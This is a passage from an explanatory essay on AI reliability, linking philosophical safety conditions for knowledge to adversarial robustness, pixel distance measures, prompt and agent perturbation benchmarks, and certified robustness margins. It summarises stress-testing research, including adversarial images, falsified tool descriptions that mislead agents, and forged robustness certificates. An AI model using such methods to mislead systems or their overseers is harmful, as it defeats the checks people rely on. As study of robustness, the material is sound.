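If a billion people each translate one label tomorrow, the chance of at least one wrong translation is 63 per cent. If they translate ten labels each, it is 99.995 per cent. The second figure is certainly high, though people may disagree about the first.

Tonight each user believes, for each of her ten labels, that the service will translate it correctly. If all these beliefs are knowledge, no close world contains a wrong translation. But at least one translation will almost certainly be wrong, so some close world must contain a wrong translation.

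On average, ten of the ten billion translations will be wrong, so the users who receive them can't have known they would be right. The argument still applies to the other 9,999,999,990, because the chance tonight that all of them will be right is only about 0.005 per cent.

Someone might accept that only some users know, and limit the number so that there is a high chance that everything they know between them is true. If "high" means at least 99 per cent, the limit is about ten million translations, or one in a thousand. But there would be no good reason for one user's belief to count as knowledge when her neighbour's did not.

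The AI version doesn't depend on physics. *Quantum probabilities and the conjunction principle* (2012), a reply to Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, identifies a key premise of their argument, that future events never quite have a chance of 1. For the translation service, ordinary mistakes are enough to make that premise true. Even if the software always gives the same output for the same label, there is still a chance tonight that someone will send a label it gets wrong.

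Independence matters more, because a faulty update can affect every user at once, whereas marbles dropped in separate houses have no such shared cause of failure. In the extreme case, the service would go wrong tomorrow either for everybody or for nobody. The chance of at least one wrong translation would then be one in a billion, however many people used the service, and the argument would fail. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio note that their argument doesn't need full independence, but it does need a high chance that at least one marble tunnels.

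### What to give up

One solution is to let a person count as knowing something even if it is false in a small share of close worlds. A user then knows that the service will translate her label correctly, because it does so in nearly all close worlds. The operator doesn't know that all ten billion translations will be right, because nearly all close worlds contain a mistake. Many engineers would be happy with both conclusions.

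The drawback is that people can know several things without knowing what follows from them. A traveller might know that the label is right, and know that if it is right she should take two tablets, without knowing that she should take two tablets. Suzy could also know, before she opened the newspaper, that her lottery ticket had lost, though Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think we might come to accept that.

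They are more troubled by an example about a match. A pyromaniac believes that a dry match will light when he strikes it, because matches of that brand always have. This one is a dud, but a freak burst of radiation lights it anyway. His belief is true, and it is also true in most close worlds, where the match lights normally. But he was lucky, and the safety condition was meant to rule out this kind of luck. If a belief only has to be true in most close worlds to be safe, almost any belief with a high chance of being true counts as safe, and closeness adds little to probability.

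Another solution keeps the ban on error but judges closeness separately for each person. The worlds that are close for one user may include wrong translations for strangers but none for her. This explains how she can know that her own labels are correct. It doesn't help an operator who has a belief about each of the ten billion translations, since at least one of those beliefs will almost certainly be false. On this view, the operator would have known more about some of the translations if she hadn't formed beliefs about the others. Giving extra weight to the facts that matter most to a person leads to equally odd results. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine someone who knows that his friend Bill will survive the night but doesn't know that Fred will, because he doesn't care about Fred.

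Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore consider judging closeness separately for each belief. The operator can then know of any particular translation that it will be right. But she doesn't know that all ten billion will be right, because that belief has its own set of close worlds and, since a mistake somewhere is almost certain, some of those worlds contain one. On this version, Suzy still didn't know from the odds alone, and the pyromaniac still didn't know. However, someone can know each of many things without being able to know them all together. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call that consequence "far from devastating" and treat this version as a serious option. If they are right, good grounds for trusting each use of a service are not automatically good grounds for claiming that the service will never fail.

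The remaining option is to give up the principle that anything with a high chance happens in some close world. Williamson does not think chance and closeness are directly connected in this way. Without the principle, every user whose translation will be right may know that it will be. If all ten billion translations will in fact be right, an operator who has safe beliefs about each one and combines them properly could know tonight that there will be no mistakes, even though the odds against that are about 22,000 to one.

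That is hard to accept, because the safety condition got much of its appeal from ordinary ideas about danger, and a service that is almost certain to make a mistake tomorrow is surely in danger of making one. Williamson's defence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a possible event may be remote because it would go against a trend, even if no law of nature rules it out. This is plausible for one tunnelling marble but much less plausible for the whole translation service, where the trend is about ten mistakes a day. A day with no mistakes would go against that trend, and at this rate there would be one about every sixty years.

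Long chains of reasoning raise the same problem. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy makes a million deductions in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong unnoticed. There is a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake, but she makes none. Each step was excellent, so she seems to know her conclusion. John, who can't follow the reasoning, overhears the conclusion and believes it, but he doesn't seem to know it. Yet his belief is true in the same close worlds as hers, so safety can't explain the difference. Anyone who trusts the output of a long automated calculation they can't check is in John's position.

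### What "close" means

These disagreements are partly about the word "close". 3:16am reports that Hawthorne has pointed out that philosophers who all accept the safety condition may have different things in mind, whether danger, chance, similarity or normality.

If closeness depends on chance, and any chance of error rules out knowledge, then people know almost nothing about the future. This view also counts too many beliefs about the past as knowledge. A past event no longer has any chance of having gone differently, so a stubborn belief about last year would be safe as long as it was true.

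Measuring closeness by similarity also has problems. In an example of Sosa's, a woman drops a rubbish bag down the chute of a tower block and expects it to reach the basement within moments. According to Pritchard, any world where the bag gets stuck differs noticeably from ours. Hawthorne replies that, in physics, tiny differences among particles can produce strange results on a large scale. If so, there are worlds extremely similar to ours in which the bag never reaches the basement, and she doesn't know that it will.

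Dutant explores normality with the case of Andy, a Manchester United supporter lost in an Italian city. Andy has just taken off his team cap because of the heat. He asks a woman the way to the station, and she gives him correct directions. She supports Inter Milan, and would have sent him the wrong way if he had kept his cap on. Andy could easily have been misled, yet many people would say that he now knows the way. Dutant's explanation is that a world in which she lies is less normal than the actual one. But Dutant thinks the judgement that Andy knows may be mistaken.

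Unlike closeness, normality also isn't symmetrical. If one world is close to another, the second is equally close to the first. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, argue that this symmetry doesn't fit what people can learn from instruments. Bjorn steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. If he weighs roughly that, he can rule out weighing far less. But if he weighs far less and the scale is badly wrong, he can't rule out weighing 175.4. A symmetrical relation would let him rule out the other weight in both cases or in neither. Normality allows the difference because a working scale is more normal than a broken one.

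*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) defines normality in terms of probability, relative to a question. A person ranks the possible answers by how probable they are. She can rule out the least probable ones, provided that the answers she keeps have a total probability of at least, say, 99 per cent. Suppose the question is how many flips a fair coin will take to land heads. Before the first flip, she can know that it will take no more than seven, because the chance of a longer run is under 1 per cent. For any one question, whatever she knows is highly probable, and she can combine any number of the things she knows and know the result.

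The approach has the awkward consequence that she knows a seventh flip won't land tails, even though, for all she knows, the coin will be flipped a seventh time. This conflicts with a principle that Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne describe as compelling in *Knowing Against the Odds*: if you know that a coin is fair and it may be flipped, then for all you know it will land tails.

On this approach, what the user of the translation service can know depends on the question. If the question is whether the service will mistranslate one particular label, the chance is one in a billion, and she can rule it out. Suzy could likewise know that her ticket lost if the question were only about her ticket. If the question is which of the ten billion translations will be wrong, the most probable single answer is "none", but its probability is only 0.005 per cent. To reach a total of 99 per cent, she has to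 keep that answer and every possible combination of up to 18 wrong translations. She can then know that no more than about 18 will be wrong, but not that hers won't be among them.

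## From similar worlds to similar inputs

Nobody can measure the distance between two possible worlds, so engineers measure the distance between inputs. If a small change to a photograph would make software misread a road sign, they treat the misreading as a close possibility. They can calculate this distance without settling the philosophical dispute over how to compare worlds, but a small change to the world can change the input a lot, and a large change to the world can change it only a little.

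In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) replaces possible worlds with images, using the example of software that reads handwritten digits. The software robustly reads an image as a 2 if it also reads every relevantly similar image as a 2, much as a safe belief has to be true in every close world. Engineers usually make "relevantly similar" precise by choosing a measure of distance and a threshold, but Hornischer proves that a fixed threshold causes problems if it has to apply to every image.

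### Measuring a change to a picture

A computer stores a black-and-white picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, running here from 0 for black to 1 for white. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, define the measures that researchers most often use to compare two such lists. Write xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i in one picture and yᵢ for its brightness in the other. Then:

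largest single-pixel change (L∞) = the largest value of |xᵢ − yᵢ|

straight-line distance (L2) = √(the sum of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all pixels)

Suppose a picture of a road sign has 100 pixels. A fleck of dirt on the lens darkens one pixel by 0.5. A passing cloud darkens all 100 pixels by 0.1.

| Change | Largest single-pixel change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fleck of dirt | 0.5 | √(0.5²) = 0.5 |
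| Passing cloud | 0.1 | √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 |

The cloud changes the picture less than the dirt does if we measure by the largest change to any single pixel, but more if we measure by straight-line distance. If the software fails after both changes, an engineer who tests every picture within a largest single-pixel change of 0.2 will find the failure caused by the cloud and miss the one caused by the dirt. An engineer who tests every picture within a straight-line distance of 0.7 will find only the failure caused by the dirt.

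Neither measure depends on what the pixels show. In a picture with a million pixels, darkening every pixel by 0.01 gives a straight-line distance of 10, and hardly anyone would notice. Turning a 10-by-10-pixel patch from white to black gives the same distance, but on a distant sign it might cover a digit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that these measures weigh all pixels equally, although some, such as those that form edges, matter more to people.

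Sharif and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing people altered pictures. In one study they changed about 4 per cent of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, choosing the pixels to mislead. People then named the original digit only 3 per cent of the time. Software that also gives a different answer for such a picture may be right, because the picture now shows something else.

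### The X-ray and the hacked record

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh (2023) considers measuring the distance between worlds by the distance between images, and rejects the idea with two examples. He imagines a hospital that uses software to check chest X-rays for Covid.

Suppose a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side. Almost nothing else would be different, so that world is close. But the light and dark parts of the two X-rays would not line up, so the distance between the images could be very large. For example, if a row of alternating black and white pixels shifts by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, which is the greatest distance possible.

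Real photographs behave similarly. Sharif and colleagues describe two small colour photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that look much the same after a slight shift or rotation. Software nevertheless took the altered dog for a cat and the altered horse for a truck. The straight-line distance from each original was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the largest single-pixel change was at least 0.87 out of 1, both far greater than the margins researchers normally test. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), researchers tested a much smaller movement, shifting the frame of a photograph by a single pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. When they chose the most damaging direction, even the most accurate model they tested gave a stable result on fewer than 63 per cent of photographs.

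The patient's position could also mislead the hospital's software, which in Vandenburgh's example has learned to rely partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. That space happened to differ between the healthy and the Covid X-rays in the training data. An engineer who tested only small changes in pixel brightness could easily miss this problem.

The other example shows the opposite case. In one world, a patient with Covid has an X-ray taken. In another, the patient is healthy, but someone has broken into the hospital's records and made his X-ray look exactly like the first patient's. The distance between the images is zero, but the worlds are far apart because a great many things would have to change to turn one into the other.

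Identical inputs can also come from worlds that are close together. Russell's clock, stopped at twelve, looks the same at noon and five minutes later, but someone who trusts it is right only at noon. Similarly, if a road crew forgets to take down a temporary 30 sign, a photograph of it taken today may match one taken yesterday, when the limit still applied. A measure that compares only inputs gives zero for the clock, the sign and the hacked record, so it can't show which of these errors could easily happen.

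Vandenburgh concludes that closeness between worlds doesn't immediately reduce to distance between data. He thinks a better formal measure would be worthwhile, but philosophers would need to check it against their judgements about particular cases. Hornischer leaves room for such a measure by allowing a state to contain more than an input, such as the training data or the setting in which people use the system. If a state also included the patient's health, the hacked record would no longer be at zero distance. But someone would then have to decide how much weight to give a patient's recovery relative to a change in pixels.

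### Measures based on the eye and on the scene

One response to the X-ray is to measure how similar two pictures look to people. Nobody can calculate this efficiently, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses an approximation called LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal activity for each. The results match people's judgements fairly well.

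A neural network can also be misled. In *E-LPIPS* (2019), researchers searched for pictures that LPIPS scores as very close to an original, and found some that looked wildly different from it. They also found pairs that looked alike but that LPIPS scores as far apart. Their own version compares the pictures after many random alterations. It was harder to mislead but needs more computation, because each score requires many comparisons.

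Another response is to measure the change to the scene in front of the camera. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes a moved picture by how far it has shifted sideways, how far it has shifted up or down, and the angle by which it has turned. With only these three numbers to vary, researchers can work through a grid of combinations. On this kind of measure, a patient's three-centimetre movement counts as three centimetres, however many pixels change.

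Measuring the scene also lets researchers test changes that alter the right answer. Vandenburgh discusses software that tells gulls from warblers and has learned to associate water with gulls. Replacing the gull with a warbler while keeping the water is a simple change to the scene, but the software then misidentifies the bird. However, this approach covers only the kinds of change that somebody has thought to list.

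### Buijsman's range of evaluation

Stefan Buijsman (2023) needs a measure of similarity for a different purpose. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, he asks which inputs someone should count when judging whether an AI system is reliable enough to justify believing its latest output. He works within reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

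If we judged reliability over all possible inputs, almost every system would count as unreliable. Most possible images are meaningless static, and software also fails on many realistic ones. In one test that Buijsman cites, a model recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong, and mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. He thinks people can still be justified in believing such a model when the scooter is upright, so the range of inputs that count has to be smaller.

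An obvious candidate is the range of normal circumstances, which the philosopher Peter Graham defines as those in which a process acquired its function. For an AI system, these might be the circumstances in its training data, though that data can leave out normal things, such as a stop sign with a few bits of tape on it. They might instead be the circumstances its designers had in mind, but designers can be wrong about what they have built. The language model GPT-3 surprised its developers with how many tasks it could do, and Buijsman sees no reason to distrust it on a task merely because nobody planned for it.

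"Normal" in the everyday sense doesn't work either, as he shows with software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that such software was about 99 per cent accurate for white men but only 65.3 per cent accurate for the group with the worst results. Nearly all the faces in both groups are normal. If the groups were equal in size, the accuracy across all their faces would be about 82 per cent, which is too low for a white man and too high for someone in the other group.

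Counting the inputs that the system could easily have received gives the same unhelpful average, because when people use the software on the whole population, the next face could easily belong to anyone. A woman whose face the software has just classified needs to know how well it classifies faces like hers.

Buijsman therefore limits the range to inputs similar to the actual one and outputs of the same kind. If software reports a hammer, an assessor should look at other cases in which it reports a hammer, and at cases in which there was a hammer but it reported something else. The kind of output matters because image software tends to recognise teapots and cats well but screens and printers poorly.

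As an example of a distance, he gives a formula for tabular data such as loan applications:

distance = the sum, over all variables, of (the difference in that variable ÷ how much the variable typically varies)

Suppose age typically varies by 10 years among applicants and income by £10,000. Someone who is 5 years older than an applicant and earns £20,000 more is then at a distance of 5/10 + 20,000/10,000 = 2.5. Without dividing by the typical variation, income would account for almost all of the distance.

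Buijsman adds that the changes should be plausible, so an assessor need not ask how the software would handle a face with a third eye. The range of inputs also has to be reasonably large. Someone who always adds when asked to multiply will get 2 × 2 right, so their method would look perfect if the range contained only that problem.

Buijsman compares his proposal to Williamson's safety condition, but the two can give different verdicts. Williamson rules out any error in a close case. Buijsman asks what share of similar cases come out right, because he is interested in justified belief rather than knowledge. At an ordinary sign, System B would probably pass Buijsman's test, since nearly all small changes to the photograph leave its reading correct. It would fail Williamson's if the one change that causes a misreading counts as close.

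The proposal also relies on a similarity measure that groups faces as Buijsman does, and pixel distance might not. A photograph of a white man in deep shade could be closer to one of a Black woman in the same shade than to one of him in sunshine. So Buijsman's range solves the problem of averages only with a good measure of similarity, which is hard to find, as the X-ray example showed.

### Small changes to a prompt

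The same problem is worse for text. Changing one letter in "Do not take with milk" gives "Do now take with milk", which means the opposite. "Avoid dairy products while using this medicine" shares no words with the original but gives much the same advice. Counting changed letters would put the dangerous version very close to the original and the harmless one far away.

Researchers often avoid the problem by asking whether the right answer stays the same when the input changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Brittlebench* (2026) treats a change as preserving meaning if it doesn't alter the expected answer or remove anything needed to work it out. It applies four kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the tests.

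| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos did more damage than paraphrases to all three models, although a paraphrase changes far more of the text. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. The most harmful change also differed between models. Padding was the worst for Llama but almost harmless for GPT-5. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, but the results show that the amount of text changed is a poor guide to the damage.

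Checking whether an altered prompt has the same right answer as the original gives only a yes or a no, so adding ten pages of irrelevant text and adding a single space would both pass. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of ways to alter prompts, offers something closer to a scale. It includes translating a prompt into another language and back, which changes the prompt more when the other language is more distant from the original.

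*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares typos, formatting errors and paraphrases by how far each moves a model's internal representation of the prompt. This gives an exact number, but the number depends on the model being tested. A typo that severely disrupts the model may well register as a large change, which would make the resulting failure seem reassuringly far away.

None of these measures determines how close the corresponding worlds are. A traveller asking about her medicine could easily have made a typo, rephrased the question or pasted in the whole leaflet. All three prompts come from close worlds, however much their text differs.

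### One altered step in a long task

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching files and sending emails, and each action can affect the next. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one source of information at a time, such as the user's request or a tool's description, while keeping the goal the same and the task solvable. They tested ten models on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and on 25 tasks that involved using software tools. The models lost an average of 21.8 per cent of their score on the professional tasks and 26.4 per cent on the others.

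For one of the models, Hunyuan-3-High, the smallest kind of edit to its tools did the most harm. Rewriting a tool's description, for instance to claim falsely that it could open only certain files, lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by about 5 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a false description causes no error message. The comparison is rough because each group had about 20 cases and the tasks differed between groups.

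A single wrong action near the start can also derail everything after it, as *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) observes. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed an altered version of a task it had completed in its original form. In 27 of these runs, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 of the 30, its first visible error was to accept a false value and use it in later work.

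This leaves either the original alteration or the difference between the whole successful run and the whole failed one to measure. The original alteration is the better choice because modal closeness measures how little would have to differ for the failure to happen. A failure that spoils forty later steps can still be close if changing one word would cause it.

Comparing whole runs is still useful for judging how predictable an agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares runs by the order of the actions and by how often each type occurs. Suppose an agent searches, reads, reads again and books a ticket on one run, and reads, searches, reads and books on another. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions, a distance of 0.5. The distance by frequency is zero, because both runs contain one search, two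 readings and one booking. The agents in the study were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them.

Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times with identical instructions, and the agents often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, even though deliberate randomness was turned off wherever the model allowed it. One remaining cause of variation was how busy the computers running the model were, so an agent that succeeded could have failed on the same input in a close world where other customers sent fewer requests.

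If an agent sometimes fails on an input and sometimes succeeds, the nearest failure is at distance zero, so distance to failure needs a new definition. An engineer could instead look for the smallest change to the input that makes the agent fail on more than, say, one run in a hundred, but that definition includes a probability.

### What a distance has to satisfy

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling something robust is incomplete until the speaker says what stays stable, what changes, how far it may change and how much deviation is acceptable. A distance and a margin answer only the question of how far. They can stand in for modal closeness if they meet two conditions:

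1. If the system fails in a close world, its input in that world is within the margin.
2. If the system fails in any world where its input is within the margin, it also fails in some close world.

When a distance breaks condition 1, tests miss failures that could easily happen, as with the patient who stood to one side. When it breaks condition 2, tests flag failures that are remote. No distance that compares only images can meet condition 2 for a good system, because a hacker could attach any X-ray to the wrong patient. The distance has to include the facts that make an output right or wrong, or the assessor has to state the assumption that the records are genuine. Someone also has to set the distance independently of the tested system's responses, because otherwise those responses could make the system's failures look remote.

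Condition 2 matters a great deal for System B. Almost every ordinary photograph is within 3 per cent of one that it would misread, but this makes a misreading close only if the altered photograph could easily have reached the camera. The alteration is a particular pattern spread over perhaps a million pixels, and camera noise would have to change a great many of them in the right way at once to produce it. If closeness depends on the total amount of change, the world in which this happens is close, like the one in which a few lottery balls fall differently. If closeness depends on how many separate things would have to go differently, the misreading is more like the racehorse bomb, but it needs thousands of unlikely results instead of three. In that case, as long as nobody is trying to produce the pattern, System B's failures are remote as well as rare, and System A has no advantage over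 it in closeness.

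## Why a fixed margin of robustness cannot hold everywhere

Suppose engineers have agreed on a good measure of the distance between photographs. A regulator might then want a guarantee that whenever the software reads a sign in a photograph as 30, it also reads every photograph within a stated distance of the original as 30. The reading "30" would be robust at that margin wherever it occurs. Hornischer proves that, on a plausible assumption about the photographs, no useful sign reader can meet this condition, not even a perfect one.

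### From 30 to 80 in eleven coats of paint

A vandal turns a 30 sign into an 80 sign by painting in the two strokes that close up the 3. She applies eleven thin coats, and a fixed camera takes twelve photographs, one before she starts and one after each coat. The brightness of the new strokes falls from 1 (white) to 0 (black) in equal steps of 1/11, or about 0.091. Nothing else changes, so each photograph is about 0.091 from the next, measured by the largest single-pixel change.

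Now suppose that the reading "30" is robust at a margin of 0.1 wherever it occurs.

1. The software reads photograph 1 as 30.
2. That reading is robust and photograph 2 is only 0.091 away, so the software reads photograph 2 as 30.
3. That reading is robust too, so the software reads photograph 3 as 30.
4. Nine more steps of the same kind lead to photograph 12, which the software also reads as 30.

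But photograph 12 shows an 80. If the software reads it correctly, it must read some earlier photograph in the row as 30 and the next one differently, so its reading of that earlier photograph is not robust. The same argument works for a smaller margin with a longer row. For a margin of 0.01, the row has 102 photographs in steps of 1/101.

Hornischer's theorem covers any behaviour and any connected set of realistic inputs, meaning a set in which any input can change gradually into any other without becoming unrealistic along the way. If a behaviour is robust at a fixed margin wherever it occurs in such a set, it occurs on every input in the set or on none. Software that answers "30" to every input, for example, meets this robustness condition. A better measure of distance doesn't avoid the result, because the argument works for any kind of similarity as long as a chain of similar inputs joins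 every pair.

Suppose that the sign counts as an 80 from photograph 7 onwards, and that perfect software reads it accordingly. This software has no failures, but its readings of photographs 6 and 7 are not robust at 0.1, because its answer has to change where the right answer does. A lack of robustness therefore does not always mean that a failure is close.

Computer scientists had noticed the problem before. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that, unless a model is degenerate, some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between two answers. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that every non-trivial classifier of real-valued inputs breaks the condition, whatever the margin. Hornischer's version is harder to dismiss because he requires robustness only on realistic images, whereas the inputs that cause trouble in these two papers may be meaningless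 static.

### Gaps between the classes, and feeling cold

The argument fails if the realistic inputs form groups separated by more than the margin. Suppose software checks whether a warning lamp is lit, and every photograph of a lit lamp differs from every photograph of an unlit one by at least 0.5 in some pixel. No series of realistic photographs, each differing from the last by less than 0.1, connects the two groups, so the software can answer "lit" for one and "unlit" for the other with a margin of 0.1 around every realistic photograph.

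Hornischer accepts that a fixed margin is achievable for tasks like this, but many tasks have no such gap. Even the lamp task has one only if the lamp never dims. A slowly failing bulb would produce the missing photographs between lit and unlit, and the argument would apply again.

Hornischer compares his proof with Williamson's argument about feeling cold. A woman feels cold at dawn and hot by noon, but she warms up too gradually to notice any change from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she can know that she does. Knowledge has to be reliable, so if she can know at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson infers that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it. Similarly, software can read a sign as 30 without doing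 so robustly.

Both arguments resemble the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. That puzzle depends on the vagueness of the word "heap", and some philosophers suspect that one of the arguments depends on the vagueness of "cold". But one can't reject Hornischer's argument by appealing to vagueness, because the software either outputs "30" for photograph 6 or it doesn't.

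### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer also proves a more general theorem that doesn't mention distance. He leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined and considers four principles:

1. If a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
2. A trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs.
3. If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For example, the software might robustly not read a clean 80 sign as 30.
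4. If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that no slight change can trick the system into it. More exactly, the system either shows the behaviour or robustly doesn't show it.

Each principle is plausible, but together they imply that a trustworthy behaviour never changes between similar inputs.

To see why, call a photograph a trap if the software doesn't read it as 30 but does read some similar photograph as 30. For the perfect software above, photograph 7 is a trap. Suppose the reading "30" is trustworthy. By principle 4, it is also trustworthy that photographs are not traps. If there were a trap, principle 3 would imply that some photograph is robustly a trap, meaning that it and all the photographs similar to it are traps. By definition, the software reads none of these as 30. But then the first photograph has no similar photograph that the software reads as 30, so it isn't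 a trap, which is a contradiction.

This contradiction rules out traps. So if the software reads a photograph as 30, it reads every similar one as 30, and the reading can't change along a chain of similar photographs.

The proof adapts a paradox that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, according to which every truth is already known if every truth can be known. Suppose it rained on a certain field a thousand years ago and nobody knows it did. Nobody could ever know both parts of that truth, because knowing about the rain would make the other part false. A robust trap is impossible for a similar reason. A trap requires a similar photograph that the software reads as 30, but no such photograph can exist if the software robustly doesn't read the original as 30.

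With a fixed margin, we can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting Principle 3. It looks like the easiest principle to give up because, while it is reasonable to expect that there is some sign the software robustly doesn't read as 30, it is much less reasonable to expect that there is a photograph surrounded by traps. But Hornischer shows that if "trustworthy" just means "robust at that margin wherever it occurs", all four principles are true. To avoid the conclusion, we have to understand robustness differently.

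### One margin, some margin or a high probability

Hornischer compares three readings of "robust". One fixed margin for all inputs is too strong, because it rules out useful systems for most tasks.

A weaker version requires only that each input has some margin, which can shrink as the input approaches a boundary. Suppose the software reads the vandal's sign as 30 when the new strokes are brighter than 0.5. A photograph with strokes at 0.6 has a margin of 0.1, and one with strokes at 0.51 has a margin of 0.01. Every photograph read as 30 has some margin, yet the software can still read an 80 correctly. There is a trap at exactly 0.5, but no photograph is surrounded by traps, so principle 3 is false here. This version also avoids some of the dispute about distance, since the usual pixel measures agree on which inputs have some margin.

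Hornischer argues that this is too weak. A typical neural network calculates a score that varies continuously with the image, and gives an answer when the score passes a cut-off. In his example, the network estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers "yes" above 0.9. If the estimate is 0.91, a small enough change to the image will leave it above 0.9. Every "yes" therefore has some margin, however badly the developers trained the network. The margin may be too small for a computer to represent. Setting a minimum size would solve that problem but bring back the fixed margin. System B could also pass, because its correct readings can all have some margin even though almost none has a margin of 3 per cent.

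Hornischer finds a probabilistic interpretation of robustness promising. It gives each photograph a probability distribution over similar photographs, with the most similar ones the most likely. A reading of a photograph is robust if a photograph drawn from that distribution would get the same reading with a probability above a threshold such as 0.7.

In the row of twelve, suppose that half the probability stays on the photograph itself and a quarter goes to each neighbour, except that the two end photographs, which have only one neighbour, keep three quarters. If the software switches from 30 to 80 between photographs 6 and 7, its readings of those two photographs each have a 0.75 probability of staying the same. Every reading in the row is then robust even though the software reads both numbers, which a fixed margin of 0.1 would not allow.

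That result depends on how much probability stays on the photograph itself. If the probability were spread evenly over thousands of intermediate shades, a photograph just before the switch would have almost half the probability on the other side, and its reading would not be robust. So a regulator who measures nearness by probability may still have to accept some readings that are not robust.

The probabilistic interpretation suits systems whose answers vary at random. In Hornischer's example, someone asks a language model for an interesting fact about Paris. The model mentions Paris robustly if the probability that its answer mentions Paris is above the threshold. But he recognises that a threshold below 1 brings back the problem of many small chances, so two readings can each be robust when the pair is not.

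### How much engineers can prove

Although no useful sign reader has a fixed margin at every realistic photograph, engineers can prove that it has one at particular photographs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a method that limits how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose engineers build a network so that moving the image by some straight-line distance never moves the list of scores by more than that distance. The gap between the two highest scores can then shrink by at most √2 times the distance, which gives:

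proved margin = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ √2

If the score for 30 is 0.9 and the score for 80 is 0.7, the proved margin is 0.2 ÷ √2, or about 0.14. The software can calculate this for each photograph as it reads the sign. Brau and colleagues call this number a certificate, though it is not a regulator's decision. It proves only that the reading is stable, so if the software has misread the sign, it will make the same mistake throughout the margin.

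Researchers therefore report the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a proved margin. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 81.7 per cent at a straight-line margin of 36/255, or about 0.14. The same network classified 92.7 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the paper's best network reached 41.2 per cent at the same margin.

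A margin of 0.14 is small. In a CIFAR-10 image, it is equivalent to darkening every brightness value by about 0.0025. The passing cloud in the earlier example darkened every pixel by 0.1, about forty times as much.

Failing to prove a margin doesn't show that the margin is missing. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) started with a network that strong attacks could not fool on 72.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images when they changed each pixel value by at most 2/255. They tried to prove a margin for ten of the images, but their program ran out of time on all ten. They then trained a second network to make proofs easier and proved the margin for 65.1 per cent of images. The second network's accuracy on unaltered images was 79.2 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent for the original.

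The method has made little progress with transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved margins for a transformer comparable to those for older types of image classifier. The calculation that standard transformers use to compare parts of their input has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes.

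The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found networks with mathematically correct proofs that changed their answers within the proved margin when run on a real computer. He also showed that an adversary who controls a network's internal settings can produce false proofs for ordinary test images. Engineers can correct for rounding, but a regulator needs to check that they have.

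### What a regulator can certify

A regulator can certify that a stated share of test photographs has a proved margin of robustness but not, in general, that every realistic photograph has one. The share is informative about actual use only if the test photographs are representative of those the system receives in deployment. So a certificate based on distance also depends on how often different inputs occur.

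Hornischer's theorem allows that share to be close to 100 per cent. It implies only that some realistic photographs lack the margin, and these may be as rare as half-painted signs. System A has a 3 per cent margin at almost every ordinary photograph, which is consistent with the theorem. In the CIFAR-10 result, 11 per cent of the images had a correct answer but no proved margin, and the theorem doesn't require the figure to be that high.

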